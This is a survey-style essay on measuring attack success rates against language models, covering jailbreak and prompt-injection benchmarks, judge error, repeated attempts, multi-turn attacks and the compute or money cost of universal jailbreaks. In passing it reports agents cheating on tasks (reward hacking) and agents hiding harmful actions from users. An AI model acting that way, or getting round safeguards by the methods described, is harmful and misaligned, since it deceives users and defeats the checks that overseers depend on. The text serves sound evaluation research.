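Success within *k* attempts counts a request as broken if any try works. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) instead propose counting a success only if all *k* verdicts are harmful. They argue that a prompt that works once in ten tries shouldn't count the same as one that works every time. If each verdict is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, a request counts as a success under their rule with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls as *k* grows.

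One study tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, though the largest drop given in the abstract is 30 points. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0, which makes it give the same response the same verdict every time, eliminated the drop in success rate. One attack's ten-verdict rate was 32% with the judge's temperature at 1.0 and 86% at 0. So the ten checks were measuring randomness in the judge, not in the model under attack. If each check had used a new response from the model, some of the drop should have remained even with the judge's temperature at 0.

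This finding about judges is useful and suggests a simple fix, which is to run the judge at temperature 0 and report that setting. A consistent judge can still be wrong, however, and one that mistakes a translated-back request for compliance will do so every time. The stricter rule changed the attack success rates but not the ranking of the attacks.

The sample size is unclear. The main text mentions ten prompts with five runs of each attack, in which case a drop of 24 points would be 12 runs out of 50, but the appendix gives 1,000 prompts.

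### Repeating plain requests

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from reliability engineering, in which testers stress a component to find out how often it fails. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) sends the same prompt to a model many times and estimates the probability that a single response fails. It uses no jailbreaks, so it measures how reliably a model handles direct requests.

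Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. A conventional test, with three responses per prompt, gave average safety scores between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. Broadwater then collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures than in the conventional test.

That result was close to guaranteed, because each extra response is another chance to fail, so the share of prompts with no failure in *k* responses shrinks as *k* grows for any model whose answers vary. The expected failure rate per response is the same with three responses per prompt as with 100. More responses make the estimate of that rate more precise for those 90 prompts and show whether the failures are concentrated in a few of them. Broadwater found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

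A model's answers can vary between repeated attempts even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Monteuuis and colleagues put 20 harmless questions to two commercial models ten times each at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

How the tester defines a failure turned out to matter a great deal. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N E4B with GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions, using 9,000 responses from each model:

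| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or failure to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often did not refuse but also did not produce harmful content, and GPT-OSS often produced gibberish. Repeating the test more times would not show which of these a deployer should worry about.

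Broadwater converts the rates into expected incidents, such as 5,361 harmful responses from Gemma per 100,000 queries. That figure applies only if all the queries resemble the 90 test prompts. Ordinary users mostly ask for other things, so a deployer would need to know what share of real traffic resembles the test prompts before using the figure.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

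Running thousands of attempts per prompt is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method estimates the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the prompt's observed success rate, but it is unreliable for prompts that rarely succeed. If a prompt's true chance of success is 0.5% per attempt, there is a 61% probability that 100 attempts will produce no successes. The method then gives an estimate of zero for any number of attempts, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

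In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how the probabilities are spread across all the prompts. They assume a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1 that can approximate Model A, Model B or many cases in between. They choose the parameter values that make the observed success counts most likely.

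Under this assumption, the share of prompts that remain unbroken shrinks at a predictable pace. If *S<sub>m</sub>* is the measured success rate within *m* attempts, the predicted rate within *k* attempts is

$$S_k \approx 1-(1-S_m)\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{a}$$

where *a* is one of the two fitted parameters. A larger *a* means that the rate climbs faster. For example, if 60% of prompts break within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.3, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken 40% by 0.1<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 0.5. That leaves 20% unbroken, so the predicted rate is 80%.

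Tests of the method covered 159 prompts and 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method using the same number of attempts. A few of the 12 cases were easy because the true rate was close to 100%. In nine, the prediction was too low, once by 6 points, and so understated the risk.

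The experiments also show that the prediction matters because the order of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the letters in a prompt had a lower one-shot rate than an attack that uses a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the random attack had the higher rate, and after 1,000 it led by 93% to 75%. The order of the fiction and rewording attacks in the study by Nguyen and colleagues reversed in much the same way.

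The method is weak for very large numbers of attempts because a beta distribution assumes that every request can eventually succeed. The predicted rate therefore always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even for a model like Model B. The predicted risk also includes any false alarms from the judge that build up over repeated attempts. After 1,000 attempts with the random attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured rate was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other.

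### Reporting a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario

Some developers now publish two rates from the same test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, includes results from Shade, an automated attacker that the testing company Gray Swan ran against the model. Shade made up to 200 attempts at each scenario (a specific harmful task) and adapted its approach as it went. The report gives an attack success rate, the share of individual attempts that obtained a harmful response, and a break rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did.

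Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any area. Shade succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, but in most of the scenarios in other areas, which included cyberattacks and influence operations. The rate per attempt alone would not have shown this difference.

Reflection points out that Shade deliberately explores many unproductive paths, so its rate per attempt depends on the attacker's search as well as the model. A clumsier attacker would produce a lower rate. The rate can also depend on when the attacker stops. If the attacker stops as soon as a scenario breaks, and one scenario breaks on the first attempt while another doesn't break in 200, the rate per attempt is 1/201, or 0.5%, and the break rate is 50%. The rate per attempt is most relevant when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker, for instance when the provider closes accounts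 after repeated violations. If they have none, the break rate is the better guide.

The same document also uses the term "attack success rate" for a different test, in which each run contains one fixed malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads. The rates on that test, 3.1% and 3.6%, aren't comparable with Shade's results because the attacker never adapts or tries again.

### Which measures are recounts

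The table shows how closely these measures are related. It gives the expected results for models A and B, assuming 50 independent attempts per request and a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate, or rate per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Success within 50 attempts, or break rate | 92% | 5% |
| Requests with no success in 50 attempts | 8% | 95% |
| Requests that succeed on all 50 attempts | almost 0% | 5% |

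A tester who has recorded the label for every attempt can calculate all four rows from those records. If the records also show which version of the attack produced each label, the tester can calculate Union Coverage and VSM as well. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal present this as an advantage, since anyone who reports the best version must already have run the others. Although these measures use the same labels as the one-shot rate, they give a reader information that it doesn't, because many different sets of records produce the same one-shot rate.

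A tester who has run each request only once, however, has no repeated attempts to recount. The additional attempts in APST or in Shade's search give that tester new data on how success is spread across requests. The prediction method of Feng and colleagues also needs some repeated attempts, but it then assumes the shape of the spread instead of gathering more evidence. Judging the same response repeatedly gives new data about the judge.

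### Conversations instead of single prompts

Responses to single prompts can't show what happens when an attacker replies to a refusal, however they are counted. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with both single prompts and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt its messages during the conversation. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks.

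Across 15 models, single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%, and the two tests ranked the models differently. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both had single-turn rates of about 34%, but Grok had the highest multi-turn rate (88.30%) and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest (7.89%). GPT-5.4's rate was 2.74% in the single-turn test and 24.68% in the multi-turn test, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 18.10% and 73.35%. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models.

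Multi-turn rates were higher than single-turn rates for some models and lower for others, which makes the gaps harder to interpret. All three Amazon models had lower rates in conversations, by 26 to 35 points. Extra turns alone can't make a model harder to break, because an attacker with several turns could always open with the single prompt. The two tests must therefore have used different requests or attack methods, which may also explain some of the increases for other models. The results clearly show that single-turn rates are a poor guide to multi-turn rates on these tests, but they don't establish how much of each gap comes from the conversation itself.

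An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. The pattern at Amazon may therefore be unusual.

One comparison in the newer study is cleaner because the tests stay the same. Turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, cut the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Either test would lead someone to choose reasoning mode, but the benefit looks much smaller on the single-turn test.

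The multi-turn sample averages about 466 attacks from fewer than 100 conversations per model. That is enough to distinguish a model with an 88% success rate from one with 8%, but the eight models with the lowest multi-turn rates all fall between 7.89% and 16.20%, and many of them could change order if the test were repeated. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly because they were known to work, and they did not recheck the success labels. The percentages therefore describe how these models did on a deliberately hard set of attacks, not the chance that a real attacker will succeed.

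## The case for reporting the plain rate

Researchers found most of the problems described so far by comparing the number of successful attacks under two sets of conditions. The plain rate is simple enough for outsiders to examine this way, which is a good reason to keep reporting it.

The plain rate counts something that happened. If a tester reports a rate of 15% on 200 requests, a sceptical developer can read the 30 harmful responses and dispute them one at a time. Readers can also understand without much explanation that attackers obtained a harmful answer to 30 of 200 requests, whereas they need to know how the scale works to interpret a score of 62 out of 100.

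A plain rate also needs no explicit weights, whereas the designer of a composite index has to decide how much each component counts. This is only a partial advantage, because the usual formula weights every request equally, so whoever chooses the mix of requests sets the weight of each category. If an attack works on 10% of phishing requests and 50% of weapons requests, its rate is 18% (36/200) on a set of 160 phishing and 40 weapons requests, but 30% (60/200) on a set with 100 of each. Readers can reweight the categories only if the tester publishes the counts for each one.

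The mix of attacks matters in the same way. In Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, Conley and Chang grouped the multi-turn attacks by strategy, such as role play. Within a single strategy, attack success rates for the most and least exposed models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. A developer would not learn which weakness to repair from an average over all the strategies.

Anyone who has the responses can recompute the rate with a better judge, but this depends on what the tester recorded. Erez and colleagues could check Garak's judges only because they had the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

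### Describing one result and comparing two

Chouldechova and colleagues accept the rate as a description but object to unsupported comparisons of rates. In their example, a new attack has a rate of 0.65 against 0.40. They accept that the judge recorded more successes for the new attack, and ask for support only for the claim that it is *better*.

The case for the plain rate is strongest when the tester holds the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts fixed. In July 2026, Anthropic published such a comparison for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and the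 chance of success on a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The judge could still err more often on one model's responses than on another's, but the reader knows that the models faced the same test.

More often, developers report results from different tests. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by 2026. Anthropic reported results from several tests, including one with 129 browser environments. OpenAI reported how its model handled known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks, and Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Each published rate may describe its own test well, but nobody can use these rates to rank the four companies.

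### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

An outside organisation can produce comparable rates by running the same tests on everyone's models. Gray Swan, the company behind the Shade attacker, launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models.

The unit of a plain rate includes the number of attempts. Gray Swan labels its results on chemical and biological misuse "Chance of a break within one attempt", so a reader who sees that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical misuse and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% knows that both figures describe an attacker who tries once. Gray Swan labels its results on reward hacking (cheating to complete a task) as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

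The attack budget is larger for prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, the news site iAfrica reported, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 15 attacks are all different, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, so the figure measures exposure to a varied attacker rather than to one attack repeated 15 times.

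No plausible amount of judge error could reverse the 92-point gap between the best and worst models. But even with a perfect judge, a tester would need about 45,000 independent trials per model before the 0.2-point gap between Argon and Carbon exceeded the usual margin for chance.

Stating the units also keeps some results from seeming to conflict. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, people broke Nemotron on 11.4% of attempts, far below the 94.3% in the other test. But at 11.4% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time. The two tests used different attackers and tasks, so the figures needn't agree exactly, but most of the apparent conflict comes from the number of attempts.

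Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how much a reader loses when a tester reports the success rate for only one attempt budget. On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and 100 attempts 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A reader who knew only the 4.7% figure and assumed that every attempt had the same independent chance would have predicted 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The first prediction is fairly close but the second is far too high, so a tester who has run 100 attempts should publish success rates for more than one attempt budget.

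By that standard, the single-attempt results on chemical and biological misuse are limited evidence. A 1.4% success rate on one attempt is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1.4% to 19% within 15 independent attempts. iAfrica reports that the tracker also found these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, which is the result that matters most for a patient attacker.

In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still ranked last on prompt injection, a benchmark outside those 12.

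Outsiders may reuse the charts and data with attribution, but they can't inspect the test items, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. This is reasonable because a developer could train a model to resist the exact items in a public test and lower its rate without making it much safer. However, it also means that nobody outside the company can go through the items one by one, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the political prompts, and check that each is a request for something harmful.

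### A low rate bounds safety from one side

Suppose an attacker can use any attack from some set *A*, and α(*a*) is the true probability that attack *a* succeeds on a request from a given population. A defender facing a competent attacker cares about the best attack in the set:

$$\alpha^{*} = \max_{a \in A}\, \alpha(a)$$

A tester estimates α(*a*) for one or a few attacks. None of these rates can exceed α\*, so a measured rate estimates a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. A rate of 60% shows that an attacker can do at least that well. A rate of 1% is compatible with any α\* from 1% to 100%, because an untried attack may do better.

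The floor holds only if a real attacker could use the tester's attack. An attack that needs a copy of the model's weights sets no floor for people who can only type into a chat window. The judge's false alarms must also be rare, or the measured rate may exceed α\*. The floor applies only to the population of requests in the test, so a high rate on deliberately hard cases doesn't set a floor for the failure rate in ordinary use.

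Testing an attack on more requests can tighten the limit on that attack's success rate, but it doesn't limit the success rates of untried attacks. If an attack fails on all *n* requests, the largest true rate α that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives α of roughly 3/*n*. Zero successes on 100 requests are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero on 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

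In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

Newer defences hold up better but show the same pattern. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* described agents that researchers had hardened against injection. Standard attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected model, so the higher rate reflects tasks that were harder to defend as well as the attackers' persistence.

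The rate's two uses call for different tests. A fair comparison between models uses the same attacks on each, but a fixed set of attacks gives a weak lower bound on how often attacks can succeed. Adapting the attacks to each model raises that bound, but differences between the models' rates then partly reflect differences in effort and luck. Testers can reasonably do both and label the results separately. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on every model, and it also holds public contests in which people adapt their attacks to models whose names they don't know.

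Red teaming can be useful without a rate, because one harmful response that an expert has read and confirmed is enough to refute the claim that a model never gives such answers. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism and call it an "existence proof", since it shows that a failure is possible and may reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. The tester doesn't need a representative sample or a confidence interval, and only that one judgment has to be correct. For the most dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, a developer would want to know about a single harmful response whether the rate was 5% or 0.05%.

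### What to report with the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose quantities that are worth comparing, check that complying with the requests would count as a failure, and report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. They also want anyone who reports a best-of-many rate to show that the attack beats repeating the plain request. Adding an interval to account for chance brings the minimum to five items.

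| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set | Where the requests came from, how many there are, and who checked that they are harmful | Harmless requests raise every model's rate |
| Attempts | Tries per request, whether the attacker adapts, and how tries combine into one result | 4.7% and 63% can describe the same model |
| Judge and its error | The rule for success, with true and false positive rates for each model and attack | Differences in judging look like differences in safety |
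| Baseline | The rate for unaltered requests with the same number of tries | The attack gets credit for repetition |
| Interval | The range of rates consistent with the sample, calculated over requests | Chance differences turn into rankings |

The definition of success can affect the rate as much as the judge who applies it. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. An agent that forwarded a private file and then mentioned it would have counted as a failed attack, so the 3.2% understates how often attackers got an agent to do something harmful.

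Confidence intervals need care when there are many attempts. One set of results from Gray Swan's contests lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about a hundredth of a percentage point. The real margin is probably wider, because the attempts came from 4,508 people, 1,179 of whom broke a model at least once, and anyone who finds a trick that works is likely to use it again.

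The research that Help Net Security described suggests that such counts can mislead. One automated attack tool broke 69% of practice tasks and another broke 33%. Yet new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tests against a model retrained on the first tool's larger collection of successful attacks, compared with 11 of 40 against a model retrained on the second tool's. The researchers attribute this at least partly to tools repeating one trick in different words. The test is small, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A tester should therefore treat the request, or the person attacking, as the unit when calculating an interval, and report how many distinct techniques the successes involved.

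All five items fit into a short statement. For the running example, a tester might write that an attack with ten tries per request obtained harmful answers to 30 of 200 requests (15%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 21%), and that ten tries per request without the attack obtained harmful answers to 12 of the same 200 (6%). The tester would add that the judge had a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02 on 100 hand-labelled responses from this model and attack, and would state where the requests came from and who checked them.

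*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* has a longer checklist, and three of its items matter for almost any published rate. The first is the attacker's access, since someone who can only send prompts is in a different position from someone who can plant a document for the model to read. The second is a measure of usefulness, which exposes a defence that works by breaking the system. The third is the model's version, date and settings, because companies change closed models without announcing it. Settings alone can halve a rate, as reasoning mode did for Grok 4.1 Fast, and the Cisco researchers found no public benchmark or model card that disclosed this kind of variation, Help Net Security reported.

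## Measuring what a successful attack costs

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works for a fixed amount of effort. Security engineers more often assume that an attacker with unlimited resources would get in, and ask how much effort it would take, which they call the work factor. For example, trying every possible key always breaks a cipher with a 128-bit key, so this attack has a success rate of 100%. But it can take up to 2<sup>128</sup> trials, which is more than anyone can carry out.

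The measured cost of a successful attack is an upper bound on what a competent attacker would have to spend, because an untried attack may be cheaper. Similarly, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability.

### Risk-compute curves

*Risk Under Pressure* applies the work factor to jailbreaks and measures effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to run a model. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens (word fragments), so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens.

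The researchers add up the operations for every model involved in an attack, including the judge. They tested three types of attack. A template attack wraps the request in a ready-made prompt, so each attempt requires one response and one verdict from the judge. A rewriting attack also uses a second language model to reword the prompt, which adds that model's operations to the total. A gradient attack uses the model's internals to optimise a string of characters, and each step counts as 131 passes over the prompt, plus the response and the verdict.

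Each attack gets up to ten queries per request and stops at the first success. For each query budget *k*, the researchers plot the average number of operations per request against the share of requests broken within *k* attempts. They call this a risk-compute curve and summarise it in two ways.

Compute to 50% risk is the average compute per request at the smallest budget λ for which the success rate reaches one half:

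$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

If the attack success rate never reaches the target, the value is infinite. The value is an average over all requests, including those where the attack failed, so it is not the compute needed for one success. At 20 TFLOPs per request and a 50% success rate, 200 requests use 4,000 TFLOPs and yield about 100 successes, or 40 TFLOPs per success.

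Average efficiency is defined as the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. This is the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1, but the paper reports it as risk per TFLOP, so the published values must involve a further division by compute. They add little information beyond the compute to 50% risk, since dividing 0.5 by that compute gives the reported efficiency to within 15% in 21 of the 24 cases where the compute is finite.

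The main test ran direct attacks on nine open models, with 200 requests and ten runs of each set-up. Four of the models were stages of Tulu3, an 8-billion-parameter model: the base model before any safety training, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR). The table gives the success rate within ten queries, then the compute, in TFLOPs, needed to reach 50% risk.

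| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 base | 100%, 59.3 | 100%, 11.2 | 100%, 9.2 |
| Tulu3 SFT | 31%, infinite | 42%, infinite | 50%, 52.4 |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 54%, 503.6 | 79%, 72.4 | 90%, 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36%, infinite | 98%, 31.3 | 86%, 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67%, 189.0 | 75%, 44.8 | 83%, 24.5 |

The Tulu3 base model is the clearest case where measuring compute reveals a difference that the attack success rate misses. All three attacks succeed on every request, but the gradient attack needs more than six times as much compute as the template attack. A defender learns more about the attacks than about the model from this difference, because a model with no training to refuse probably complies almost immediately, so the measured compute is roughly that of one attack step.

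The attack success rates alone show the paper's main finding about Tulu3, that safety peaked after supervised fine-tuning and then declined. They also show that SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, failed against the gradient attack.

An attacker who can choose among the three attacks would use templates, which reached 50% success with the least effort on all nine models. The large figures in the gradient column therefore offer no protection. The gradient attack is also quick in practice, taking 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. Cryptographers would consider that work factor too small to be useful, so these figures help compare models but aren't evidence that attackers will give up.

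### How far compute to 50% risk repeats the success rate

The template attack has a finite compute figure for all nine models, so its column can be used to compare them all. In the table below, rank 1 is the easiest model to break, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Compute to 50% risk | Rank | Success rate | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 1 | 99% | 2 | 1 |
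| Tulu3 base | 9.2 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 3 | 98% | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 4 | 86% | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 5 | 94% | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 24.5 | 6 | 83% | 7 | 1 |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 25.7 | 7 | 90% | 5 | 4 |
| Tulu3 DPO | 40.9 | 8 | 67% | 8 | 0 |
| Tulu3 SFT | 52.4 | 9 | 50% | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12. Spearman's formula for the rank correlation of *n* models gives

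$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{72}{720} = 0.90$$

The rank correlation is negative if compute and success rate are both ranked from lowest to highest, because higher compute goes with a lower success rate. The same calculation gives about 0.96 for the gradient attack and 0.97 for the rewriting attack. Tied models share a rank.

This close agreement is unsurprising because both numbers come from the same curve. The success rate is the curve's height at the end of the budget, and compute to 50% risk is the amount of compute at which the curve reaches 50%.

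Four of the 36 possible pairs of models rank in opposite orders by compute and by success rate: Tulu3 base and Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B and Tulu3 RLVR, and SafeRL and Tulu3 RLVR. In each pair, the smaller model looks easier to break by compute but harder by success rate. For Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for SafeRL and Tulu3 RLVR, the difference in compute is within the margins of error. Four pairs are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect if model size caused some of the difference between the two rankings.

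Rankings also don't show how far apart models are. The template attack has similar success rates on Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 7B, 99% and 94%, but attacking the larger model takes 2.8 times as much compute. The difference in compute is the best argument for the index, provided it reflects better safeguards.

### Model size, infinite values and a ten-query limit

A higher compute requirement often doesn't mean that a model is more resistant to attack. The operation count is proportional to the number of parameters, so a larger model takes more compute to attack even if the attack succeeds after the same number of steps. Under the gradient attack, compute to 50% risk rises 20-fold from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, while the number of parameters rises about 15-fold, so most of the increase would have appeared with no improvement in resistance. The template attack's compute rises much less, probably in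 part because the judge's compute doesn't grow with the model under attack.

Including the judge in the cost of an attack is questionable, since a real attacker can just read the answer. Someone who attacks a hosted model pays the provider's price per token, regardless of how many operations the provider's computers perform.

Compute to 50% risk is infinite whenever an attack falls short of 50% success, so it hides differences that the success rate shows. The gradient attack has infinite compute to 50% risk against both Tulu3 SFT and Qwen3 4B, although it succeeded on 31% of requests to one and 36% to the other. Average efficiency can distinguish some of these cases. On Tulu3 SFT, the gradient and rewriting attacks both fall short of 50%, but the rewriting attack is seven times as efficient.

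The threshold also causes problems for models close to it. Tulu3 SFT has a template success rate of 50%, with a margin of two points across ten runs, so some runs probably fell just short of the threshold. The compute figure for those runs would be infinite, as would any average that included them. The reported average is 52.4, so it probably excludes the runs in which the model best resisted the attack.

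An infinite value means only that the attack didn't succeed within ten queries. Gradient attacks often run for hundreds of steps, and the one in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised ran for 500. If more queries were allowed, many of the infinite values might become finite, and the order of the models could change.

The judge can also count a harmless answer as a success. In the paper's worked example of the rewriting attack, the base prompt asks how to download pirated files without getting caught. After ten steps, the rewritten prompt asks how to share open-source software, the model explains, and the judge records a success. The judge is given the rewritten prompt but not the base prompt, so it can't detect that the request has changed. One example doesn't show how common this is, but it gives some reason to doubt the rewriting attack's rates of 97% and 98% on several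 models.

The researchers repeated the tests on another set of 100 requests and got almost the same ranking of models, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 for the compute metrics and 0.96 to 0.99 for the success rate. This is evidence of reliability, but some requests were in both sets, and a measure that depends partly on model size will give similar results partly because the models are the same size in both tests.

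### The price of a universal jailbreak

Outsiders don't know how many parameters the leading commercial models have, so they can measure the cost of an attack in money but not in operations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the non-profit research group FAR.AI, gives a price for breaking each of four such models.

One study estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It built 1,000 attacks by combining 67 known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per area. Only those that did well went on to 24 more and then to the full 72.

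The headline price is the money spent on the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5, based on 63 jailbreaks, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on 18. The attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose price is listed as more than $14,200.

The headline price mostly reflects how often attacks succeed. Gemini's price is 4.8 times Grok's. A factor of 3.5 comes from the number of jailbreaks (63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini), and the remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the cost of testing, which depends on the provider's prices and the length of the responses. If a provider halved its prices, its model would look easier to break even though its safeguards had not changed.

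The $14,200 figure is an estimated lower bound, not a measured price. As with zero successes on 1,000 requests, finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.3%. At that share, an attacker picking from the same pool would need about 333 attacks on average to find one that works, and $14,200 is the estimated cost of that search. The bound holds only if the pool contains a universal jailbreak. It also depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tested, and would have roughly doubled after 2,000 attacks without a success, with no change in the model.

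The same figure appears wherever the search found nothing, including in biology for Grok and Gemini. The formula multiplies by each model's own price per attempt, so identical bounds for four differently priced models look like a common ceiling. They can't be used to tell which model has the best biology safeguards.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this, because $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and no jailbreak worked in biology.

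Judge errors may explain some of the biology results in which no attack passed. On 600 hand-labelled responses, the automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. With those error rates, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to pass. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time would be expected to score only 67%. The real effect is probably smaller, since a judge is more likely to miss borderline answers than clear ones, and ten expert-built attacks did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge missed only 11% of the successes in cyber, so an attack needed a considerably higher true success rate to pass in biology.

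Timm and colleagues also calculate a more realistic price, for an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak and gets little benefit from near-copies of the same idea. On these assumptions, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206 in the four areas where it broke, and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581. The models rank in the same order under this and every other change of assumptions they tried, but this tests only the comparison of Grok with Gemini, because the other two models never broke.

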